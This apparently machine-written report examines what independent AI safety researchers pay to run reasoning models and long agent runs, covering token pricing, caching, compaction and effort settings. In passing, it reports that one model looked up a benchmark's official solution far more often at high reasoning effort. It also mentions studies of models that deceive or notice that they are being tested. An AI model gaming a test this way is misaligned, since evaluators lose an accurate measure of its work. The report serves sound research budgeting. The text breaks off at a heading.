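# The cost of running reasoning models and long-horizon agents in independent AI safety research

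## What a safety study pays for when it runs a model

AI safety research studies how AI systems behave and fail, including whether a model deceives its users, breaks its operators' rules, helps with dangerous work, or acts differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. Much of this research involves giving a trained model a task, recording the output, changing something and trying again. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable models, called frontier models, and keep them on their own servers. Outsiders use these models through a paid interface (an API) that meters how much text goes in and out.

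Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, as opposed to training it. A short answer costs a cent or two. One attempt at a task by a model that works by itself for hours can cost tens of dollars, and a study may need thousands of these attempts.

### Tokens and the bill for one run

Providers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, so a thousand words make about 1,300 tokens. A research paper in PDF form comes to about 125,000. Prices are quoted per million tokens, with one rate for input (everything the model reads) and another for output (everything it writes). For the main Anthropic and OpenAI models, an output token currently costs five times as much as an input token. Cached input, which is text the provider has already processed in an earlier call,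 has a third, much lower rate.

OpenAI computes a customer's charge by applying the right rate to each of these categories and adding up the results. Leaving aside smaller fees, that gives:

cost per run = (input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of its current Opus 5.5. The session uses 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million ($0.25) and 15,000 output tokens at $25 per million ($0.375). An hour on Anthropic's hosted agent service adds $0.08, for a total of $0.705. The same session would cost $0.58 at Opus 5.5 prices. This is a light session, since adding one research paper would more than triple its input, and an agent that rereads its growing history at every step soon passes 50,000 tokens.

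### Models, agents and runs

Most frontier models are now reasoning models, trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Providers usually charge for this reasoning trace as output, even when they hide it from the customer.

An agent is a model that acts over many turns by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the results. The scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory, adds to the cost. Anthropic charges for tool names, descriptions and results as input. Its standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request, or 2.6 cents at $4 per million tokens. Web searches cost a further $10 per thousand.

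The phrase "the cost of testing a model" is therefore ambiguous. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) points out that a test of an agent is a test of a model, a scaffold and a token budget (the most tokens a run may use before the researcher stops it) together. Small choices in the scaffold can multiply the cost tenfold, so two groups that report results for the same model may have paid for quite different tests.

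A run is one complete attempt by a model or agent at one task. Papers also call it a rollout, a trajectory or an episode. A condition is one setting that a study compares with others. For instance, a prompt with a warning and the same prompt without it are two conditions. A repeat is another independent run of the same model on the same task under the same condition. Researchers then have to score the outputs, and when there are thousands, they commonly use a grader model, a second model that reads and scores the first model's outputs.

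### The cost equation

These quantities combine in a simple way:

total cost = models × conditions × tasks × repeats × cost per run + grading

A small study with 3 models, 2 conditions, 100 tasks and 5 repeats requires 3 × 2 × 100 × 5 = 3,000 runs. The table shows three cost levels for those runs. For each level, it gives a token count that would produce that cost at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, without caching.

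| Kind of run | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per run | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question and answer | 500 | 900 | $0.02 | $60 |
| Agent on a modest task | 250,000 | 50,000 | $2 | $6,000 |
| Agent on a long task | 5,000,000 | 1,500,000 | $50 | $150,000 |

All three rows use the same design. A graduate student could pay for the first out of pocket, but the third costs more than many academic researchers can spare from a grant. Because the terms multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the cost of runs. Adding a third condition to the long-task study would cost another $75,000.

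Grading is the one term outside the product, though it also grows with the number of runs. Suppose a grader reads 50,000 tokens from each of the $2 runs and writes a 500-token verdict, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Grading then adds about 10 cents a run, or $315 for the study. It can cost much more when the marking scheme is detailed. PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, has thousands of grading criteria. Hugging Face puts an attempt at one paper with OpenAI's older o1 model at about $400 and the grading at $66 with a cheap grader. Using o1 as the grader would have raised the grading cost to about $830, roughly twice the cost of the attempt.

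### Why safety studies need so many runs

A score by itself rarely answers a safety question. Suppose an agent deletes a log file in 8% of its runs. That figure is hard to interpret until the researcher knows how often the agent does so when the prompt forbids it, when nothing in the task suggests that anyone will look at the log, or when deleting the file doesn't help the agent. Each of these is another condition, and the number of conditions multiplies all the other terms in the equation.

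The number of runs grows quickly even in modest studies. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) tested how well agents find the cause of a change in a mechanical system. This is an engineering question, but safety researchers also use this kind of design. The study used four agents and three simulated systems, and varied four features of the task: whether the agent gets a description of the system, how noisy the data are, whether it sees labelled examples, and whether it answers directly or writes a program that answers. Testing every combination of these features, with two settings for each, would make 16 conditions, or 192 runs across the four agents and three systems before any are repeated.

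Studies need repeated runs because a model can act differently each time it is given the same task. Models pick each token partly at random, and in an agent run an early difference can change everything that follows. Hugging Face cites results on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Safety researchers often study this variation itself, since a model that behaves badly once in fifty attempts will show no bad behavior in most samples of five. The number of repeats a study needs depends on its statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

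Academics outside safety also pay for repeated runs. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of searching for better computer programs, using three language models and two main tasks, and ran each method five times with each model. If each task had its own five runs, the total was 90 runs (3 × 3 × 2 × 5). The models were cheap, but each run was a search through many candidate programs.

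Researchers repeat the work when a new model comes out, because findings about one model may not hold for its successor. New models come out often. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* counts eight releases by four companies in that month. Customers also switch quickly. According to the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, model versions released in the six months to 30 September 2026 brought in over 80% of the company's revenue from July to September. A safety result about a model from the previous winter therefore concerns an older system than the ones that account for most of the company's paid use, by revenue.

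Providers also retire old models. TecAdmin lists 11 December 2026 as the date OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 and o3, among others. After that, a group that tested o3 and wants to add a condition can't run the model again through OpenAI's interface. It has to choose another model and pay for the whole comparison again, including the baseline.

### List prices in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). The prices were unchanged after Anthropic finished updating its model range in November, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5*.

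The tier above has become cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched the model on 17 November at 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra. Not every price is falling. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 and, according to TecAdmin, scheduled both prices to double on 1 December.

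Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented hardware, cost far less than any of these. Peng and colleagues used a provider to run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a small open-weight model, and paid $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The last column below shows what the study of 3,000 modest agent runs would cost at each price, with 250,000 input and 50,000 output tokens per run and no caching.

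| Model | Date of price | Input, per million | Output, per million | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $12,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $12,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | $4 | $20 | $6,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | October 2026 | $0.15 | $0.60 | about $200 |

Models differ in how finely they split text into tokens and in how much they write before they finish, so the last column, which assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, makes the comparison look more reliable than it is. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, yet Franzen reports Anthropic's claim that typical work costs about 40% less because the newer model needs fewer tokens. Anthropic also cut the price of cached input by 60% at the same time, which probably accounts for part of the saving. The claim is the vendor's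 own, and a safety researcher's tasks may not be typical. A pilot of a few dozen runs gives a better estimate of the cost per run than any price list.

A business can use this table to pick the cheapest model that does the job, but a safety researcher often has to run the specific model the study is about. For example, 3,000 runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra hides its mistakes.

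### Who pays the list price

An independent group here means a university team, non-profit, evaluator or public institute that studies frontier models without being part of the company that builds them. Examples include METR, an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Hugging Face argues that academic groups, safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical ability when evaluating frontier agents, and describes the field as "paying retail every time". Anthropic notes that academic and research discounts "may be available" and negotiates volume discounts case by case, but it publishes no rate for either, so a group writing a grant application has only the list price to budget from.

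A researcher inside a lab faces a different price because the lab pays for chips, power and data centres but does not charge itself a margin. Outsiders could only guess at the size of that margin until Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, on 26 October. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculated from the filing that the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion from them. That left about 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

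At that average ratio, the study that costs an outside group $6,000 would cost Anthropic about $880, and the $150,000 study about $22,000. In the first half of 2025, $6,000 worth of use would have cost Anthropic nearly $5,300. At least by this measure, most of the lab's cost advantage over outside groups has developed in the past year.

The ratio is a rough guide because it is an average over all models and all kinds of customer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that many customers pay by the token, while others pay a fixed monthly subscription. Subscribers can get far more for their money. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that someone who uses the full allowance of Anthropic's Claude Ultra plan receives $11,726 worth of Opus 5.5 a month at list price, 58.6 times the fee (ITHome, 3 December 2026). Few subscribers presumably come close to that, but if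 heavy use is at all common, customers who pay by the token, including independent researchers, must be contributing more than the average margin.

Serving cost also excludes the cost of developing the model. When OnlyCFO counts half of Anthropic's research and development spending, an admittedly arbitrary share, as a cost of serving customers, the margin for the first half of 2026 drops to about 55%. The figure without development costs is still the relevant one for a researcher comparing the two bills, because the lab has to develop the model whether or not its safety team runs another experiment.

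Scarcity is a more serious complication. Anthropic says in the filing, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it has operated where "customer demand exceeds available compute". During such a shortage, chips used by the safety team can't serve paying customers, so the lab loses those sales as well as bearing the serving cost. The real cost of an internal experiment to the lab is then between the serving cost and the list price, and it gets closer to the list price as chips become scarcer.

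## How extended reasoning raises the cost of one answer

The simplest run in a safety study is one question and one answer, with no tools. Suppose a researcher sends a 200-token question to Claude Opus 5.5, at its list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the model gives a 300-token answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) lists at $2 and $10, then grades the run. It reads everything, plus 500 tokens of marking instructions, and writes a 200-token verdict. The table shows the total cost if Opus answers at once and if it first writes 9,700 tokens of reasoning.

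| Item | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, 200 tokens | $0.0008 | $0.0008 |
| Reasoning trace, 9,700 tokens | none | $0.1940 |
| Visible answer, 300 tokens | $0.0060 | $0.0060 |
| Grading | $0.0040 | $0.0234 |
| Total | $0.0108 | $0.2242 |

The visible answer is the same length in both cases, but the reasoning makes the total cost about 21 times as high. For 3,000 runs, the bill rises from $32 to $673.

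Traces of this length are common even on problems that don't need them. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same lottery problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Both solved it by the same method, with final answers of 562 and 586 tokens. Before answering, GPT-5.2 wrote 461 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749.

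Providers charge for reasoning at the output rate but report it in different ways, which makes it easy to get a budget wrong. According to *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), Google's Gemini interface counts reasoning separately from the answer, while OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, includes it in the output count. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) notes that OpenAI's count for GPT-5.6 Terra also includes it. In the tests for *The Embedder's Dilemma*, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 1.8 million answer tokens and 14.3 million reasoning tokens. The output cost $48, but a budget based only on answer tokens would have put it at about $5.

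A limit on output usually covers both the reasoning and the answer, so a model can reach the limit before it answers. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did this on one AIME problem in preliminary tests, but never in the 360 calls of the main study. At Opus 5.5's price, a run that reaches a 64,000-token limit before answering costs $1.28 and produces nothing to score. A lower limit saves money but can make the test invalid. Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

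### Effort settings

Many providers offer an effort setting that lets the customer choose how much a model reasons, typically with levels such as none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting changes the number of tokens the model writes and, when it works as an agent, the number of steps it takes, but not the price per token. Claude Opus 5, for instance, has five settings, all priced at $5 and $25, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes what the tests cost.

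Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on four benchmarks at different effort settings. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the extra spending wasn't needed to solve them. They left out the max setting for the OpenAI and Anthropic models because it was too expensive.

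Reasoning-effort settings don't correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning. Sun and colleagues note that developers produce the levels by different methods, including training penalties for long output and interrupting the model, so "high" on one model isn't comparable to "high" on another. A higher setting can even use less reasoning than a lower one on the same model. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 716 reasoning tokens per call at medium and 417 at high, so medium cost $2.81 per thousand calls and high cost $1.91.

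Reasoning stays on when a request omits the effort setting. Moon found that the GPT-5.6 models default to medium, while Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default for Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 rejected a request to disable reasoning. Two groups that both used the default may therefore have paid for very different amounts of reasoning, and if a paper doesn't report the setting, its experiments are hard to cost or replicate.

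### What it has cost to test reasoning models

Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 testing OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks, where the model produced more than 44 million tokens. GPT-4o, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, produced about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109 to test. Wiggers (2025) reported these figures in April in *The rise of AI 'reasoning' models is making benchmarking more expensive*. DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, is an investor in Artificial Analysis, summarizes them in *Benchmarking Costs Climb*.

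o1 generated eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o and cost 25 times as much. The rest of the gap came from o1's higher price per token. In September 2026, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) still listed o1's output at $60 per million tokens and GPT-4o's at $10. At $60 per million, o1's 44 million tokens cost $2,640, nearly all of its bill.

Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and $2,400 on more than 80 others. That averages $433 for a reasoning model and no more than $30 for one without reasoning. One model, o1, accounts for over half of the $5,200. The other eleven reasoning models averaged about $220, still more than seven times the average for models without reasoning.

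More tokens and a higher price per token also explain another result from 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks* reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor in Artificial Analysis's tests, and that the price per million output tokens rose from $0.40 to $3.50. Multiplying 17 by the price ratio of 8.75 gives about 150.

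By 2026 the cost of testing o1 no longer looked unusual. Tunguz (2026) put the cost of running Artificial Analysis's main set of benchmarks, the Intelligence Index, at $3,357 for GPT-5.5 and $4,685 for Claude Opus 4.8. In June Artificial Analysis also began publishing the average cost per task.

| Model and setting | Month in 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, max | June | $0.04 |
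| GPT-5.5, xhigh | June | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | June | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | $3.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | September | $0.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | September | $3.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | September | $7.63 |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both models now have cheaper successors.

These costs aren't comparable with those of 2025. The June version of the index gave half of its weight to agent tasks, so longer tasks probably account for some of the increase. The index also seems to have become harder between June and September, since Fable 5 scored 60 and its successor only 53. It is safer to compare models tested on the same version. In June, one task on Fable 5 cost as much as 80 on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 16 points lower.

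A newer model can cost more to run even when it generates fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis found in April that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens on the index than the model before it, but cost about 20% more to run because its price per token was higher.

### Why the list price misleads

When the prompt is short, an answer costs roughly the output price multiplied by the combined length of the reasoning and the answer. A model with a lower price therefore costs more per answer if it writes enough extra to outweigh the price difference. When Chen and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-5.2's output price was $14 and Gemini 3 Flash's was $3, a ratio of 4.7. On the lottery problem, Gemini wrote 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, so its answer cost about two and a half times as much.

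Gemini 3 Flash has a lower list price than GPT-5.2, but it cost more to run on Chen and colleagues' full set of questions ($643 compared with $527). They compared every pair among eight models on nine benchmarks, and the model with the lower list price cost more in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%). A revised version of their paper, *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, used 12 benchmarks, including some agent tasks, and found a share of 32%. To test whether reasoning caused the reversals, they recalculated the costs for the original nine benchmarks as if reasoning tokens were free. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs.

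Some of these reversals reflect the settings as much as the models. GPT-5.2 ran at high effort, GPT-5 Mini at medium, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended reasoning off. The most extreme result, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku despite a lower list price, compares a model that was reasoning with one that wasn't. Researchers still can't rely on list prices alone to tell which model will cost less, because they also pay for a model at a particular setting.

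In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices, $10 and $50, and the same score on the Intelligence Index. Fable cost 2.3 times as much per task and wrote an average of 78,000 output tokens, compared with 27,000 for Astra.

Extra length matters less with the cheapest open-weight models. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models typically use 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. But output from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 per million tokens, one thirty-third of Opus 5.5's price, so an answer that used four times as many tokens would still cost about an eighth as much.

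A single average can also mislead, because a few long answers account for much of the bill. Moon measured the cost per answer on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with the effort setting left at its default:

| Model | Answers | Median cost | Mean cost | Most expensive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30 | $0.018 | $0.023 | $0.089 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 150 | $0.041 | $0.070 | $0.533 |
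| Claude Fable 5 | 30 | $0.105 | $0.216 | $1.989 |

One Fable answer accounted for 31% of the total cost of the 30 answers. A pilot without that problem would have given a mean of $0.155 per answer and a budget 28% too low. Researchers should budget from the mean rather than the median, and leave a margin for long answers that the pilot missed.

Costs also vary between repeats of the same question. Chen and colleagues ran AIME problems six times each on three models and found that the longest trace was on average 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and in one case 9.7 times. Cutting off expensive repeats to save money risks losing correct answers. On one problem in Moon's study, Sonnet 5 gave wrong answers for less than a tenth of a cent and a correct one for 39 cents.

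### Paying to read the reasoning

In many safety studies, the trace matters more than the answer. It may contain reasoning that the prompt may be a test, or a plan to mislead the user. This evidence can be a single sentence among thousands, so the grader model has to read the whole trace.

When a grader model reads the reasoning, the researcher pays for each reasoning token twice, once at the output rate when the tested model writes it and again at the input rate when the grader reads it. When output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, a grader with the same prices as the tested model adds at least 20% to the cost of the reasoning. Asking the grader four questions in separate calls would add 80% without caching. A cheaper grader reduces the cost, but Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect on scores, so researchers need to check the grader against some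 human judgments first.

Lowering the grader's own reasoning effort is probably a better way to save money. In the automated-scoring study, models marked conversations against set criteria, and more reasoning by GPT-5.4 and the mid-tier GPT models raised costs without a matching gain in accuracy. Spotting deception may be harder than this marking, so a safety group would still have to test lower effort settings on its own traces.

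Detailed labelling costs far more than a single verdict. Sun and colleagues paid $3,858 to have Claude Sonnet 5 label the individual steps of agent runs, or about $1.87 for each of 2,067 sets of labels. All the benchmark runs in their study cost $7,474.

Many providers hide the trace or return only a summary. As Moon notes, the billing records show the amount of hidden reasoning and its price but not its content. In the example at the start of this section, $0.194 of the $0.20 spent on output would buy text that the researcher can't read. Grading a summary costs less, but if the summary leaves out the sentence in which the model guesses that it is being tested, the study will miss that guess. Without the full text, a researcher also can't resample a trace from its middle to find which step changed the outcome. Open-weight models provide the full trace, but they can't replace a closed model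 in a study of that model.

### Which setting a study should use

More reasoning often raises accuracy, but the gain varies widely between models. In the AIME tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive, scored 96.7% at low effort and gained only three points with more reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored slightly lower at max (95.3%) than at high (97.3%), though a gap that small could be chance.

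A model that scores higher overall with more reasoning can also fail questions it solved with less. Inkling, an open-weight model, solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low, but failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low. Chance may explain some of these failures. A more expensive model doesn't always score higher either. In 2025 ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, measured 60.8% for OpenAI's o3 at $0.50 a task and 59.3% for o3-pro at $4.16, both at high effort.

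Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure. Compared with always using the highest, this cut the median cost by 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA, with no loss of accuracy. The method works less well for safety research, because many safety questions have no correct answer to check against, and because the high-effort sample would contain only tasks the model had failed at low effort.

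Reasoning effort can also change the behavior a safety study is trying to measure. In one coding benchmark that Sun and colleagues used, the project's history contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. A group that tested only the low setting to save money would have underestimated how often the model looks up the solution at xhigh.

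Researchers should therefore treat reasoning effort as an experimental condition. The default setting suits a study of what ordinary users encounter, but a study of the worst a model can do needs the highest setting the group can afford. When the effect of effort is unknown, a small pilot at two settings can show whether it matters. Running the whole study at both would more than double the cost of running it at the lower setting alone, because each run at the higher setting usually costs more.

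## How costs build up inside an agent run

An agent run calls the model after every action, sometimes hundreds of times, while a question-and-answer run calls it only once. Each call in an agent run includes nearly everything that has happened in the run so far, so most of the tokens billed are earlier text that the model processes again.

### Why input grows faster than the run

A turn is one call to the model and the action that follows it. In the first turn, the scaffold sends the model a starting prompt with the instructions, the tool descriptions and the task. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, and the scaffold runs it. The model keeps no memory between calls, so in the second turn the scaffold sends the starting prompt again, followed by the model's reply and the list of files. In the third turn, it sends all of that plus the second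 reply and its result.

Suppose the starting prompt has s tokens and each turn adds g tokens. The model reads s tokens in turn 1, s + g in turn 2, and s + (K − 1)g in turn K. Over all K turns, that adds up to:

total input = Ks + gK(K − 1)/2

The starting prompt contributes Ks, which grows in proportion to the number of turns. The history contributes the rest, which grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. The table uses a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and adds 2,000 tokens per turn.

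| Turns | Starting prompt | History | Total input | Longest single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 million | 2.45 million | 2.7 million | 103,000 |
| 100 | 0.5 million | 9.9 million | 10.4 million | 203,000 |
| 200 | 1.0 million | 39.8 million | 40.8 million | 403,000 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 turns almost quadruples the total input. The 100-turn run contains only about 205,000 different tokens, so the model processes each one about 50 times on average.

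Data from real use show the same imbalance between input and output. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at the software company JetBrains. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. In the example, the input-to-output ratio averages about 200 over 100 turns if the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added per turn.

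Each new turn resends the history, so the number of turns affects cost more than the length of any one message. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared coding agents that acted through Python with agents that had only a command line. The Python agents used fewer input tokens, mainly because they finished in fewer calls.

### How prompt caching changes the price

A model's calculations for each token depend only on the text up to that point, so if a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored calculations for that text. This is called prompt caching, and it suits agents well because each prompt repeats the previous one and adds a little at the end.

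Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. On Opus 5.5, where ordinary input costs $4 per million tokens, a five-minute write costs $5 per million and a read costs $0.20. The table shows the cost of the 100-turn run at these rates.

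| Item | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the model reads for the first time | 203,000 | $0.812 | $1.015 |
| Input the model reads again | 10,197,000 | $40.788 | $2.039 |
| Output | 50,000 | $1.000 | $1.000 |
| Total | | $42.600 | $4.054 |

Caching cuts the cost by about 90%. On Anthropic's interface the scaffold has to request it, so a group that overlooks the setting pays about ten times as much for the same run. A scaffold can also accidentally prevent caching, for example by putting the current time at the top of every prompt. The text then no longer matches the cached copy, so the provider processes all of it again.

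Slow tools can also raise costs, because the stored text can expire while the agent waits. If every action in the example took longer than five minutes, the group would pay the write price on all 10.4 million input tokens. The total would be $52, more than the input would cost without caching. The one-hour cache would add only about 61 cents to the $4.05 run.

Two models with the same list prices can have different prices for cached input. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but cached input costs $0.25 per million tokens on Fable and $1 on Astra. The 100-turn run would cost $7.59 on Fable and $15.23 on Astra if both used the same number of tokens.

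The gap widens in longer runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles the input and cache rates for that call and raises the output rate by half. The example run passes this threshold at turn 135. A 200-turn run would cost about $75 on Astra, five times as much as the 100-turn run. It would cost about $20 on Fable 5.1, which has no surcharge for long prompts.

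### Shortening the history

Context compaction shortens the history, which caching only makes cheaper to reread. When the history reaches a set length, the scaffold has the model summarize it, drops the earlier turns, and continues from the starting prompt and the summary. This also allows a run to continue when its history would otherwise be too long for the model to read in one call.

If the scaffold compacts the history every m turns into a summary of c tokens, the total input is roughly:

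total input ≈ K(s + c) + gK(m − 1)/2

The total now grows in proportion to the number of turns, rather than with its square. With a 3,000-token summary every 25 turns, the 100-turn run uses 3.3 million input tokens and the 200-turn run 6.7 million, including the calls that write the summaries. At Opus 5.5 prices, the full cost of a run is:

| Method | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $42.60 | $165.20 |
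| Compaction only | $14.36 | $29.33 |
| Caching only | $4.05 | $12.09 |
| Both | $2.86 | $5.80 |

For a run that already uses caching, compaction saves little at 100 turns but more than half the cost at 200.

Compaction may change the behavior a safety study measures. A summary can leave out a rule that a user gave at turn 20, or a clue that the task is a test. If the agent breaks that rule at turn 60, it may have ignored the rule or lost it from its context. Longer runs are compacted more often, so an experimental condition that lengthens runs also increases compaction. Researchers can save the full history, record where each compaction happened, and check what the summary left out. If the product under study compacts its own history, turning compaction off would make the test less realistic.

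Indirect evidence suggests that removing context changes what agents do. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested tools that shorten command output before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads it. In their main experiment, which had 2,908 runs on 103 tasks, the most aggressive method removed 38.4% of tool-output tokens, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Agents sometimes searched again for what the tool had removed or ran extra tests, and each added turn resent the whole history. In a small separate experiment, a model solved three tasks with the full text that it failed with the shortened text, and it solved no tasks with only the shortened text. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

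Tool output accounted for only about 3% of the cost in their data, so even removing all of it would have saved little. The starting prompt and tool definitions accounted for about 75%. But the runs in the main experiment averaged only about 4.5 turns, which limits how far the result applies to long agent runs. Weinberger and Hozez estimate that a token of tool output from the first turn of such a run costs about 1.6 times the input price, including the cost of rereading it on later turns. In a 100-turn run on Opus 5.5, the same calculation gives 6.2 times the input price. Trimming tool output could therefore save more in long runs, as long as it doesn't cause extra turns.

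*FlowPlan* (2026) compares several methods for reducing coding agents' token use and reaches a similar conclusion. Methods that removed repeated calls saved more than methods that shortened the context but required a lot of extra processing.

### What coding agents spend their tokens on

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, made the most detailed measurements of where these costs arise. They ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 16,000 runs. Each task asks an agent to fix a real bug in a software project. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

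Bai and colleagues found that an agent task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. Their abstract gives a rounder figure of 1,000 for both. They attribute the difference mainly to input, which they describe as growing exponentially, but the growth is quadratic when each turn adds a similar amount of text, as in the formula above.

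Input remained the main cost even with caching. In a closer study of Sonnet 4.5, cached reads were the largest expense in every phase, from setup to final checks. The cost of these reads rose steadily, while sudden jumps came from actions that added new text, such as opening a file or running tests.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found a different split with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost, because 96.3% of the input came from the cache. The two results are compatible, since the split depends on cache prices and on how much the model writes. In the cached 100-turn example, output accounts for a quarter of the cost. If the model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, and the scaffold didn't resend them, output would account for half.

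Spending more on a run didn't reliably produce a better result. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then leveled off. Across the models, accuracy often peaked at an intermediate cost. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files far more often. Stopping a run early wouldn't necessarily improve it, since an agent that is already failing tends to keep going. On the 100 tasks that every model failed, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per task than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the difference was less than half a million.

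Neither people nor models could predict these costs well. Of the tasks that experts expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour. The researchers also had each agent inspect a task and forecast its own token use. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39, so the forecasts explained at most about 15% of the variation, and all the models guessed too low. Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost about a third as much as the tasks themselves, and two older Claude models' forecasts cost more than twice as much as the tasks.

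A cheap trial run gives a better forecast. Smékal used one 11-cent run to predict the cost of other runs on the same task, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual costs.

### Budgeting for costs that vary

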